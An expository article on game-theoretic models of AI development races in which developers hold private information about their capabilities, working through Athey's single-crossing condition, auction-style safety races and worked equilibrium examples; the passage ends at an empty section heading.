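# Equilibrium existence in AI development races with private information about capabilities

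## The AI race as a game with private information

An AI race is a competition among developers, whether companies or states, to be the first to build an advanced form of artificial intelligence. Economists and political scientists study such races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A typical model has a few developers, a prize for whoever finishes first, and a choice that improves a developer's odds but takes money or adds risk, such as buying more computing power or spending less time on safety testing. The modeller works out what each developer would do, then varies the number of competitors or the size of the prize to see how the developers' choices change.

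An equilibrium is a set of plans, one per developer, such that no developer gains by switching to another plan while its rivals keep to theirs. A model's predictions describe its equilibria, so a model without one makes no predictions. Showing that an equilibrium exists is harder for AI races than for many textbook games, because a developer knows a good deal about its own systems and much less about anyone else's. Researchers usually hope for an equilibrium in which no developer randomises and more capable developers bid higher, where a bid is whatever developers put into the race.

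### Types, beliefs and strategies

When developers have private information, developer A's best choice depends on what A thinks B can do, on what A thinks B thinks A can do, and so on without end. The economist John Harsanyi avoided this regress in a series of papers in 1967 and 1968 by supposing that a lottery assigns each player a *type*, meaning everything the player knows privately that bears on the game. All players know the odds of the lottery, but each sees only its own type. Each player can then use conditional probability to calculate its beliefs about the others from those odds and its own type.

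In an AI race the type is usually capability, written x: what a developer privately knows about its own ability to build the technology. F is the distribution from which capabilities come. The general set-up in Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria*, has a finite number of players, each with a type from an interval and an action from a closed and bounded set of numbers. No single type has positive probability. A player's payoff u may depend on everybody's actions and everybody's types. A developer with capability x that takes action a therefore expects

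U(a, x) = the average of u over the rivals' capabilities, given x and given the rivals' strategies.

Conditioning on x matters when capabilities are correlated, because a strong developer then has reason to expect strong rivals. If capabilities are independent, a developer's beliefs about its rivals don't depend on its own type.

In a simple invented example, two developers, A and B, have capabilities drawn independently from the uniform distribution on 0 to 1. Each can enter a race at a cost of 3/8 or stay out. Winning is worth x to a developer with capability x. A lone entrant wins, and a coin toss decides the winner if both enter.

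A *strategy* is a rule that gives an action for every type the developer could have, including those it turns out not to have. The rule has to cover them all because B cannot tell whether A's capability is 0.2 or 0.9, so B must consider what A would do in either case.

Suppose B's rule is to enter when its capability is at least 1/2. Half the time A has no opponent, and the other half it has an even chance of beating B, so entering gives A a 3/4 chance of winning and an expected payoff of 3x/4 − 3/8. This is positive exactly when x exceeds 1/2, so A's best reply is the same rule. By symmetry, B's rule is also a best reply to A's. The two rules therefore form a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which each type's action is best for it given its rivals' strategies and its beliefs about their types. With a capability of 0.7, A enters and expects a payoff of 0.15. With a capability of 0.4, it would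 expect to lose 0.075 by entering, so it stays out.

The rule is a *pure strategy* because it assigns one definite action to each type. It is also a *monotone strategy* because, if entry counts as the higher action, a higher type never takes a lower action than a lower type does. A *mixed strategy* chooses among several actions at random, with set probabilities. Mixing arises in the same example when capabilities are no longer private. Suppose both developers have capability 0.7 and both know it. If both enter, each loses 0.025 on average. If neither enters, either would gain by entering alone. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each enters with probability 13/14, which makes the other indifferent between entering and staying out.

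Modellers prefer pure strategies partly because it is hard to imagine a board of directors deciding at random whether to build a data centre. Private information can make a developer's choice uncertain to its rival without any randomising. In the original example, B thinks A is equally likely to enter or stay out, although A knows its own capability and does not choose at random. Private information can also change who races. If A has a capability of 0.7, B has 0.9 and both figures are public, B enters whatever A does, and A, knowing this, stays out. When the figures are private, both enter.

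### How much developers can hide

Private information matters in this race only if rivals cannot infer a developer's capability from its released products. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that they cannot, at least not fully. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's findings concern unreleased internal models, including three whose training runs ended between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration in progress at 1.7 times, and METR arrived at 1.9 by including models not yet on the market. The difference is small relative to METR's 95% interval of 1.5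 to 2.8, so the existence of the hidden models is better evidence of private information than the change in the estimate. Anthropic's redactions are stronger evidence still. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". On 24 November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a similar situation at both companies. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarises that reporting, says the next models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research. That claim rests on insiders' accounts, which outsiders have no measurements to check.

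Capabilities are only partly secret, and only for a time. METR's headline figures are public, and competitors can test any model a company releases. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this by letting each firm see its rival's capability only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its internal system. The simpler one-shot models keep capability hidden until the race ends, which fits best when the important decisions are made within that lag. Developers may not know their own capabilities well either. METR found that Anthropic's researchers, like its own, were quite unsure how to read much of the redacted evidence. It is therefore safer to treat x as a developer's private estimate of its ability than as a quantity it knows exactly.

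### Three forms of race

The published models differ in who bears the cost of a bid and whether the best bid always wins. A developer's *score*, k, is the performance that decides the race, and H(k) is the probability that every rival scores below k.

In a **winner-pay race** the cost of a bid falls only on the winner. The model case is the first-price auction, in which the highest bidder gets the object and pays its own bid, while everyone else pays nothing. A bidder who values the object at v and bids b expects

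(v − b) · H(b).

Safety races have the same build. In the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, introduced, a developer picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its technology works without disaster if it wins. Precaution slows it down, so its score is k = x − s. Corner-cutting hurts only if the developer wins, because the losers' technology never comes into use. A successful technology is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where *enmity*, e, is how much a developer loses when a rival succeeds in its place. The expected payoff is

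s · H(x − s) + (1 − e) · R,

where R is the winning rival's expected safety level, counted as zero whenever the developer itself wins. With e = 1 the second term vanishes. Since s equals x − k, what remains is (x − k) · H(k), the payoff of a first-price bidder with value x and bid k.

An **all-pay race** has every competitor bear the cost of its bid. Money that a losing laboratory put into chips and electricity does not come back. With b for spending, the payoff is

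v · H(b) − b.

A more capable developer can be modelled as valuing the win more or as spending less to make the same progress. If a developer values the prize at 1 and spends b/x to bid b, its payoff is H(b) − b/x. This is the formula above with v = x, divided by x. Dividing by a fixed positive number does not change which bid is best, so developers behave the same way in both models.

The **noisy race** drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states that choose safety levels as before, but a state with score k beats a rival with score k′ only with probability

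P = exp(mk) / (exp(mk) + exp(mk′)).

The number m is *decisiveness*, or how strongly a lead in score translates into winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 1 and better than 99% at m = 10, and as m grows without limit the higher score wins for sure. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low values with a search through a wide space of untried ideas, and high values with a new version of something that already exists. Writing s′ for the rival's safety level, the payoff against a given rival is

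s · P + (1 − e) · s′ · (1 − P),

and a developer that knows only its own capability averages this over the capabilities the rival might have. Noise can go with either way of paying. Here the cost of a low s still falls on the winner, but a modeller can just as well combine a noisy contest with sunk spending.

### Two races solved by hand

Standard auction theory gives a short solution for both ways of paying when there are two players whose values are drawn independently from the uniform distribution on 0 to 1. Suppose both players bid by the same increasing rule β(v). If a player with value v instead bids as if its value were z, it wins exactly when the rival's value is below z, which happens with probability z.

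In the first-price auction the player's payoff from this pretence is (v − β(z)) · z. If the rule is an equilibrium, pretending must not pay, so the derivative with respect to z has to be zero at z = v. That gives v − β(v) − vβ′(v) = 0. The last two terms are together the derivative of vβ(v), so vβ(v) = v²/2 and

β(v) = v/2.

This candidate is an equilibrium if no other bid does better. When the rival bids half its value, a bid b of up to 1/2 wins with probability 2b and yields an expected payoff of 2b(v − b), which has a single maximum at b = v/2. A bid above 1/2 costs more than a bid of 1/2 and wins no more often, so the candidate is an equilibrium.

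In the all-pay auction the pretence yields vz − β(z). Setting the derivative to zero at z = v gives β′(v) = v, and a player with value zero bids nothing, so

β(v) = v²/2.

The check is just as quick. Pretending to be z yields vz − z²/2, which again has its only peak at z = v.

| Value of winning | Chance of winning | First-price bid | All-pay bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
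| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Having to pay even after losing reduces the bids of low-value players by a much larger proportion than those of high-value players. A player with value 0.2 expects to lose four times out of five, so it bids a fifth of what it would in a first-price auction, where only the winner pays. On average, though, a player with a given value v pays the same in both auctions, because a first-price bidder pays v/2 with probability v and an all-pay bidder always pays v²/2. Total spending averages 1/3 in both auctions, and in the all-pay auction a quarter of that comes from the loser. The equality in average payments depends on the players being alike and their values being independent, and it should not be expected of real laboratories.

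### Why existence has to be proved

Each solution took three steps: assume an increasing rule, solve the condition that small deviations do not pay (the *first-order condition*), and check the result against all deviations. The last step is the easiest to leave out, but without it the first two can produce a rule that is not an equilibrium. Two constructed examples, neither from the published race models, show how this happens.

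Take the all-pay race with uniform capabilities again, but let winning be worth 1 − x. A developer that already dominates the market may gain little from the next model, while one that is far behind gains a lot. Assume that spending rises with capability. A developer with capability x that spends like type z gets (1 − x)z − b(z), and the first-order condition gives b′(x) = 1 − x, hence

b(x) = x − x²/2.

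Substituting the formula back into the payoff shows that a developer who follows it gets the lowest expected payoff of any type it could imitate. A developer with capability x that spends like type z expects z²/2 − xz, which is lowest at z = x. With capability 0.5, it expects to lose 0.125 by following the rule, when it could get zero by spending nothing. The problem is easy to miss because the formula starts at zero and increases throughout, which could suggest to a reader that more capable developers spend more.

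No rule under which spending rises with capability can be an equilibrium here. A better chance of winning is worth more to the less capable developer, so any extra spending that is worthwhile for the stronger developer is also worthwhile for the weaker one. The game does have an equilibrium, in which spending falls as capability rises. With 1 − x as the value of winning, the all-pay solution above gives spending of (1 − x)²/2. A developer with capability 0.9 spends 0.005, whereas the false solution, in which spending rose with capability, gave 0.495.

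Sometimes there is no pure equilibrium to find. Let two developers compete for a prize worth 1 to each, with nothing private at all. Spending is sunk, and a developer that spends b against a rival's B wins with probability bᵐ/(bᵐ + Bᵐ), or one half if neither spends anything. This is the noisy race with the logarithm of spending as the score. If both spend something, the two first-order conditions force equal spending of

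b = m/4.

At m = 1 the formula gives an equilibrium in which each developer spends 1/4 and expects a net gain of 1/4. At m = 3 each would spend 3/4 for an even chance at a prize of 1, an expected loss of 1/4, and would do better to spend nothing. No other pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium either. If only one developer spends, it could spend half as much and still win. If neither spends, either could win the prize with a very small amount. The formula makes spending proportional to decisiveness, but at m = 3 there is no pure equilibrium for it to describe. The developers might still randomise, but their behaviour would then need a separate calculation.

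A game with private information may still have no pure equilibrium. Athey points to counterexamples by Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal, particularly when players' private types are correlated. Other known counterexamples arise when players choose from a continuum of actions, as they do in most race models.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team gets a higher score, then solve the first-order condition for the safety level. They justify the assumption in a footnote by arguing that a team would discard some of its capability if having more lowered its chance of winning. This makes the assumption plausible, but they do not check that the resulting safety level is a best response for every team.

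One could test each candidate by hand, as above, but most models have no closed-form solution to test. An existence theorem does not require one. Athey proves that a game with finitely many actions has a pure equilibrium in monotone strategies whenever it meets her single-crossing condition. The condition holds if, when all rivals use monotone strategies, a higher action that is worth taking for one type is also worth taking for every higher type. The race with prize 1 − x fails that condition, at least with capability ordered from low to high. The theorem is useful because the condition concerns one developer's decision at a time, so a modeller can check it without first solving for everyone's behaviour.

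## Choosing the bid and testing single crossing

A modeller can test Athey's condition in four steps:

1. Choose the type x and the order that ranks its values from low to high.
2. Choose the action a, the number that counts as the developer's bid.
3. Write down the expected payoff U(a, x) of a developer whose rivals all use monotone strategies.
4. Compare any lower action with any higher one, and find how the sign of the gain from the higher action changes as x rises.

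The modeler chooses the type and action in the first two steps, and the rest is calculation. A race that fails the test with one type or action may pass with another, even though the developers and their incentives are the same.

Write a for the lower action and a′ for the higher. The gain in step 4 is the *incremental return*,

Δ(x) = U(a′, x) − U(a, x).

In the entry example, if the rival enters with probability q, a developer that enters wins with probability 1 − q/2, so Δ(x) = (1 − q/2)x − 3/8. Δ(x) rises with x for every q, so the example passes the test.

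### Single crossing and the tests for it

The property that Δ must have comes from Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*. A payoff has the *single crossing property* if, for every pair of actions a′ > a and every pair of types x′ > x,

- Δ(x) ≥ 0 implies Δ(x′) ≥ 0, and
- Δ(x) > 0 implies Δ(x′) > 0.

Single crossing allows the incremental return to change from negative to positive as the type rises, but not from positive to negative. The size of the return does not matter. Checking the sign for every pair of actions is awkward, so modellers usually prove one of two stronger properties.

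A payoff has *increasing differences* if Δ(x) never falls as x rises. When U is twice differentiable, this is equivalent to

∂²U/∂a∂x ≥ 0.

*Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes* (Sarver, 2023) gives a version that needs less smoothness. If U is differentiable in the type x, it is enough that ∂U/∂x does not fall as the action rises. This version suits races because a developer's payoff can jump when its bid passes a rival's.

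A payoff that is never negative is *log-supermodular* if, for all a′ > a and x′ > x,

U(a′, x′) · U(a, x) ≥ U(a′, x) · U(a, x′).

Where payoffs are positive, this means that the ratio of U(a′, x) to U(a, x) does not fall as x rises. The derivative test is the previous one applied to ln U, so it requires ∂² ln U/∂a∂x ≥ 0.

A payoff can pass the second test but fail the first. Suppose, as an invented example, that in a safety race with enmity 1 a winner with safety level s succeeds with probability s² instead of s, so the payoff is (x − k)² · H(k). Suppose also that a score of 0.1 wins half the time and a score of 0.2 wins 55% of the time. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the payoff by about 0.03 for a developer with capability 0.5 and by about 0.05 for one with capability 0.8. The incremental return falls as capability rises, so the payoff does not have increasing differences. But its logarithm,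 2 ln(x − k) + ln H(k), has the positive cross-derivative 2/(x − k)², so the payoff has single crossing.

Another test covers all rival strategies at once. Write the payoff as F(a, p, x), where p is the chance of winning. This chance depends on the action in some way that the modeller does not know, because it depends on what the rivals do. The lecture slides *Supermodularity and Complementarity in Economics* state Milgrom and Shannon's result for this case, known as the Spence–Mirrlees condition. If F is smooth and ∂F/∂p is never zero, the payoff has single crossing for every possible link between a and p exactly when

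(∂F/∂a) / |∂F/∂p|

is increasing in x. In a race, a higher bid has a cost, and the ratio expresses that cost in units of winning chance. The condition holds if a more capable developer needs a smaller improvement in its chances to make a higher bid worthwhile. In a first-price auction the ratio is −p/(x − k) and in an all-pay auction it is −1/x. Both rise with x. In the example with s² the ratio is −2p/(x − k), which also rises. The test does assume that x has no separate effect on p, so it covers independent capabilities but not correlated ones.

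Whether single crossing holds can also depend on a developer's attitude to risk. Let V be the developer's utility from money, with V(0) = 0. For independent types, Athey shows that the first-price payoff V(x − b) · H(b) is log-supermodular whatever the rivals do, if ln V is concave. This condition allows mild risk-seeking. For the all-pay race, she assumes that V is concave, which rules out risk-seeking. The derivative of the all-pay payoff with respect to x is V′(x − b) · H(b), and concavity ensures that neither factor falls as b rises.

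### From one developer's choice to Athey's condition

The mathematician Donald Topkis proved that under increasing differences the best action does not fall as the type rises. Sarver's proof is short. Suppose a′ is best for the low type x, and a lower action a is best for the high type x′. Let Δ be a type's gain from choosing a′ instead of a. The low type weakly prefers a′, so Δ(x) ≥ 0. By increasing differences, Δ(x′) ≥ Δ(x). The high type weakly prefers a, so Δ(x′) ≤ 0. Both gains must then be zero, so both types are indifferent between the two actions. A higher type can choose a lower action than a lower type only when both actions are best for both types. Each developer therefore has at least one monotone best reply.

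The proof uses no derivatives and does not assume that payoffs are concave. The textbook alternative differentiates the first-order condition, and Sarver shows how that can mislead. If the point satisfying the condition is a minimum, it moves down as the type rises even when the best action moves up.

Single crossing is also the weakest condition that guarantees a monotone best action for every set of actions a developer might face, since Milgrom and Shannon proved it both necessary and sufficient. When each developer chooses several things at once, such as compute and safety staff, their theorem also requires quasisupermodularity, under which the choices complement one another. *A Comment on: "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) shows that a modeller can drop this extra requirement when comparing only two decision-makers, such as a monopolist and a social planner, but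 the result still relies on single crossing.

A game satisfies Athey's single-crossing condition if each player's expected payoff has the single crossing property in the player's own action and type whenever all the other players use nondecreasing strategies.

The condition has to hold for every player. Athey illustrates this with a game from Radner and Rosenthal in which two players each pick one of two actions, and player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if the actions match. Their types are correlated and have no direct effect on the payments. When the other player's strategy is nondecreasing, player 1 has a nondecreasing best reply because it wants to match, while player 2 has a nonincreasing one because it wants to avoid matching. Only player 2 violates the condition, and the game has no pure equilibrium.

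### What averaging can destroy

Athey's single crossing condition applies to the payoff averaged over possible rivals. This average can lack single crossing even when the payoff against each possible rival has it, so checking the payoff against one known rival is not enough.

Suppose two developers, one less capable than the other, are each considering a larger training run. In this invented example, the larger run is worth 0.5 to the less capable developer against a weak rival, and 0.2 to the more capable one, which would probably have won anyway. Against a strong rival the run is wasted, and either developer loses 0.3. Single crossing holds in each case, because the two developers would make the same decision. If the rival is equally likely to be weak or strong, the less capable developer expects to gain 0.1 from the run, while the more capable one expects to lose 0.05. Single crossing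 then fails, because only the less capable developer goes ahead.

Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, found the exact condition that prevents this. Let f(x) and g(x) be the incremental returns against two possible rivals, each with the single crossing property. Wherever f(x) is positive and g(x) is negative, the ratio

−g(x) / f(x)

must not rise as x rises, and the same must hold with f and g exchanged. Quah and Strulovici call this *signed-ratio monotonicity*. They prove that every weighted sum of f and g with non-negative weights has single crossing if and only if the two functions satisfy it.

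In the example, the ratio is the odds of meeting the weak rival at which a developer breaks even on the larger run. These odds are 0.3/0.5, or 0.6 to 1, for the less capable developer and 0.3/0.2, or 1.5 to 1, for the more capable one. At any odds in between, the less capable developer starts the run and the more capable one does not. If greater capability also cut the loss against a strong rival from 0.3 to 0.1, the more capable developer's break-even odds would be 0.5 to 1, and it would start the run whenever the less capable one did.

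*Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) shows that this condition is closely linked to the standard definition of one person being less risk-averse than another. The break-even odds suggest why, since under the condition a higher type takes every gamble between the two rivals that a lower type would take, much as a less risk-averse person takes every gamble that a more cautious one would.

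With more than two possible rivals, it is sufficient that every pair of incremental returns satisfies signed-ratio monotonicity, and this is also necessary if the result must hold for every possible distribution of rivals. The condition is demanding when a developer faces several rivals, each with its own type, because there are many combinations of types. For that case, a second theorem by Quah and Strulovici compares only combinations in which one set of rivals is at least as strong throughout as the other, but it also restricts how the incremental return varies with the rivals' types. In particular, once the return is positive, it must stay positive as rivals get stronger. Races in which the highest score wins tend to violate that restriction, because a slightly higher score makes no difference against a rival that would have lost anyway, changes the outcome against one that was just ahead,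 and makes no difference against one that is far ahead.

Increasing differences make all this unnecessary when capabilities are independent. If the incremental return against each possible rival never falls with x, neither does the average, because the weights in the average do not depend on x. Quah and Strulovici think increasing differences are often too strong an assumption, particularly when a decision-maker's utility is not proportional to money. Their example is a firm that chooses its output before it knows demand. A fall in marginal cost would raise the firm's best output at any known level of demand, but might not when demand is uncertain. They show that output still rises under uncertainty, partly by assuming that the firm's absolute risk aversion does not increase with its profit. The same problem can arise in a race model with risk-averse developers, but the published safety races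 give developers payoffs that are linear in the chance of success.

### Score or safety as the action

In the winner-pay safety race, where k = x − s, the modeller can treat either the safety level or the score as the action. The safety level looks like the natural choice because the developer decides it, but a developer that knows its own capability can equally well choose a score and accept the resulting safety level.

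In terms of the score, the payoff is

(x − k) · H(k) + (1 − e) · R(k),

where R, the term for a rival's success, depends on k because a higher score takes some victories away from rivals. If capabilities are independent it does not depend on x. The derivative of the payoff with respect to x is therefore just H(k). This cannot fall as k rises, so the payoff has increasing differences. The argument assumes nothing about the rivals' strategies. They may be monotone or not, and H may have jumps.

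The same conclusion follows case by case. Suppose a developer raises its score from k to k′.

- If the best rival scores below k, the developer would have won anyway and has given up k′ − k of safety for nothing.
- If the best rival scores between k and k′, the developer now wins. It gets x − k′ in place of its payoff from the rival's success, which does not depend on x.
- If the best rival scores above k′, nothing changes.

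In none of these cases does the gain fall as x rises. Averaging over rivals with fixed weights cannot undo that.

Increasing differences also imply that a more capable team gets a higher score, which Armstrong and colleagues assumed. More precisely, in any best reply, a more capable developer's score is at least as high as a less capable one's, except among scores that have no chance of winning, where a developer is indifferent.

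With the safety level as the action, the calculation comes out differently. Take enmity 1 to keep it short. The payoff is s · H(x − s), and its cross-derivative is

h(x − s) − s · h′(x − s),

where h is the density of the best rival score and h′ is the slope of that density. If h is flat or falling, the expression cannot be negative. If h rises steeply, it can be. A modeller therefore has to know the shape of H, which depends on the rivals' strategies and on the distribution of their capabilities.

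A constructed example shows the failure. Developer A has one rival, B, and enmity is 1. B always chooses a safety level of 0.5, which is a monotone strategy. B's capability lies in a narrow band just below 0.5 with probability 0.4 and in a narrow band just below 1 with probability 0.6, so B's score is just below 0 or just below 0.5. A has only two sensible scores. A score of 0 beats B only when B's capability is in the lower band, and a score of 0.5 beats B in either case.

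| A's capability | A's score | A's safety level | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |

With a capability of 0.8, A aims to beat only the weak B and chooses a safety level of 0.8. With a capability of 0.9, it chooses a score that guarantees a win and cuts its safety level to 0.4. A's best score therefore rises with its capability, while its best safety level halves. The gain from the higher score is 0.6x − 0.5, where x is A's capability. This gain rises with x, which is consistent with single crossing.

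Single crossing in safety levels fails, as a comparison of safety levels 0.8 and 0.4 shows. When A's capability is 0.8, A beats only the weak B at either level, so choosing the higher level raises A's payoff by 0.16. When A's capability is 0.9, A beats both versions of B at the lower level, and choosing the higher level lowers A's payoff by 0.08.

Even in the uniform race from the first section, single crossing fails when the safety level is treated as the bid, although equilibrium safety rises with capability. In that equilibrium, a developer with capability x chooses a score of x/2 and a safety level of x/2. Suppose a developer's rival behaves this way, and consider the developer's return from choosing a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.4. With capability 0.2, the return is zero because the developer loses for certain at either level. With capability 0.5, it is −0.08 because the developer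 has some chance of winning at the lower level and none at the higher. With capability 1, it is +0.08. Single crossing rules out the change from zero to a negative return as capability rises. Against a given rival score, extra safety makes no difference to a developer that would lose anyway, makes a more capable developer lose, and still allows a sufficiently capable one to win. Scores avoid this pattern because the chance of winning with a given score is the same for every type.

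The choice of action changes only what the modeller can prove. If k(x) is a pure-strategy equilibrium rule for scores, then x − k(x) is a pure-strategy equilibrium rule for safety levels. But x − k(x) may not be monotone even when k(x) is, so showing that scores rise with capability does not by itself show that more capable developers are safer.

### Scores outside a developer's reach

If the score is the action, the set of actions available to a developer depends on its capability, whereas Athey's set-up gives a player the same set of actions whatever its type. Safety levels run from 0 to 1 for every developer, so one with capability x can choose any score from x − 1 to x.

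Monotonicity still holds because the range of available scores only moves up as capability rises. Topkis's argument compares two developers where the weaker has chosen the higher score, and it requires that each could have chosen the other's score. Suppose a developer with capability 0.5 chooses a score of 0.3 and one with capability 0.8 chooses a score of 0.1. The first can choose anything from −0.5 to 0.5 and the second anything from −0.2 to 0.8, so either could have chosen the other's score. In general, if the weaker developer has chosen the higher score, both scores are at or below the weaker developer's maximum and at or above the stronger developer's minimum, so they lie within both ranges. Milgrom and Shannon's theorem covers this case because it allows the set of available actions to move up with the type.

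To fit Athey's set-up exactly, the modeller can give every type the same wide range of scores and penalise infeasible ones. A penalty of twice the distance to the nearest feasible score ensures that no developer prefers an infeasible score to that feasible one. A score below x − 1 corresponds to a safety level above 1, which would wrongly raise the payoff. The gain is at most one unit of payoff per unit of distance, so the penalty outweighs it. A score above x corresponds to a negative safety level, which is unattractive even without the penalty.

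The penalty also preserves increasing differences. The derivative of the payoff with respect to x becomes H(k) − 2 for scores that are too low, H(k) for feasible scores and H(k) + 2 for scores that are too high, so the derivative still never falls as k rises.

### Relabelling the types

The modeller can choose the order of the types as well as the action, and the simplest change is to reverse that order. The all-pay race where winning is worth 1 − x fails the single-crossing test because the derivative of the payoff with respect to x is −H(b), which falls as spending rises. If the modeller instead defines the type as 1 − x, the derivative with respect to the type is H(b), which rises with spending, so the race passes. The equilibrium in which spending falls with capability is then a monotone equilibrium in the new type.

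Reversal is not always enough. Suppose each developer privately observes a signal t between 0 and 1 about how powerful its technology will be. More power makes the prize larger and also makes a disaster more likely. Let the prize be 1 + t and the chance of success 1 − t², with a disaster worth nothing. This example is invented too. The value of winning is

v(t) = (1 + t)(1 − t²).

The value of winning, v(t), rises from 1 at t = 0 to a peak of about 1.19 at t = 1/3, then falls to 0 at t = 1. In an all-pay race the payoff is v(t) · H(b) − b. Suppose that spending an extra 0.5 raises the chance of winning by 0.45. The extra spending is then worthwhile if v(t) exceeds about 1.11, which is true for developers with signals near 1/3 but not for those with signals near 0 or 1. The net return on the extra spending therefore goes from negative to positive and back to negative, whether t rises or falls.

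The remedy is to rank developers by v instead of t. If the type is w = v(t), the payoff is w · H(b) − b, which has increasing differences. Several signals may give the same w, but this is harmless because developers who value winning equally face the same decision. The modeller need only check that v is not constant over a range of signals, since a single value of w would then have positive probability, which Athey's assumptions rule out.

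With two developers and independent signals uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the race has an explicit solution. The first-order condition from the uniform all-pay race still applies, adjusted for the new distribution of types. Each developer spends the average of its rival's value, with values above its own counted as zero.

| Signal t | Prize | Chance of success | Value of winning | Spending |
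|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 1.80 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Spending is monotone in the value of winning and hump-shaped in the signal, but the strategies are pure either way. A modeller who ranked developers by the power of their technology would find that the single-crossing test fails, and might wrongly conclude that the race has no pure equilibrium.

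Economists have used the same device in harder problems. Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, notes that single crossing may fail for one order of the types and hold for another. One of his applications is auctions of several units to risk-averse bidders. David McAdams had earlier given an example of such an auction with no monotone equilibrium under the usual order, in which a higher type values every unit at least as much. Reny ranks the types differently and proves that an equilibrium monotone in the new order exists. In another application, firms compete on price and have private information about their costs and the state of demand. Reny finds a pure equilibrium in which prices are monotone in costs but not necessarily in what firms know about demand.

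Relabelling in the signal example works because t affects the developer's decision only through v. Signals of 0 and about 0.62 both make winning worth 1, so the relabelled game treats them as one type. If signals were correlated, developers with these two signals would have different beliefs about their rivals and might want to spend different amounts. They might also want to spend different amounts if the signal affected the cost of spending as well as the value of winning. When cost is proportional to spending, at a rate c(t), the modeller can still divide the payoff by c(t) and rank developers by v(t)/c(t). If the signal changes the shape of the cost function as well as its scale, there may be no single number by which to rank developers.

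## Which existence theorem applies

Single crossing leads to a monotone equilibrium, in which more capable developers bid higher. A modeller who only needs a pure equilibrium, in which developers don't randomise, can sometimes do without single crossing, because different theorems establish the two properties.

### Pure equilibria without single crossing

The older theorems cover games with finitely many actions. Athey traces them to Radner and Rosenthal in 1982 and to Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber in 1985. A pure equilibrium exists if types are independent, no single type has positive probability, and each player's type directly affects only that player's own payoff. Milgrom and Weber also allow types to depend on a common state with finitely many values, such as whether a research method that every developer uses will keep working, as long as the types are independent given that state.

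The proofs start from a mixed equilibrium and replace the randomising with private information, a step called *purification*. In the entry race from the first section, two developers with a publicly known capability of 0.7 each enter with probability 13/14. Suppose each also sees a private number t, uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and irrelevant to payoffs. Each can then enter exactly when t is below 13/14. The rival faces the same odds as before and is still indifferent, so these pure strategies form an equilibrium. Any other set of t values with total length 13/14 would also work, so a purified equilibrium need not be monotone.

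Purification can fail when types are correlated. In Radner and Rosenthal's matching game from the previous section, the types are uniformly distributed on the triangle where t₁ is at most t₂. A short argument, not in Athey's paper, shows why no pure equilibrium exists. If both players toss a coin, their actions match half the time, so player 2, who pays a dollar for a match, pays 50 cents on average. Because the game is zero-sum, player 1 must receive that amount in every equilibrium. Suppose player 1 uses a pure rule, which assigns each type a single action. Player 2 knows that t₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and t₂, so it can choose whichever action player 1 takes less often in that range. To prevent player 2 from gaining, player 1 would have to take each action on half the types below every t₂, and therefore on half of every interval. No pure rule can do this. With independent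 types, player 2 would learn nothing about t₁ from t₂, and player 1 could take one action on the lower half of its types and the other on the upper half.

The requirement that types affect only their owners' payoffs excludes many safety races. When enmity is below 1, a losing developer cares how safe the winner's technology is. If each developer's action is its score, the winner's safety is its capability minus its score, so the loser's payoff depends on a rival's type. Using the safety level as the action doesn't help, because a rival's score then depends on that rival's capability.

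Single crossing removes these restrictions. It allows payoffs to depend on rivals' types and types to be correlated, provided the condition still holds under the correlation. Athey shows that it does if types are affiliated and a higher action becomes more valuable as a player's own type, its rivals' types and its rivals' actions rise. Affiliation is a strong form of positive correlation, in which a high type makes high rival types more likely throughout the range. Races often fail the requirement on rivals' actions. Reny notes that a first-price bidder may bid more against a slightly more aggressive rival but less against a much more aggressive one. A modeller with correlated capabilities therefore usually has to check single crossing directly.

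Single crossing also helps establish that pure equilibria exist when actions form a continuum. M. Ali Khan and Yeneng Sun proved that, with independent types and continuous payoffs, pure equilibria exist for countably infinite action sets but may not exist for uncountable ones. According to Athey, their counterexamples all violate her single crossing condition.

### A race with three spending levels

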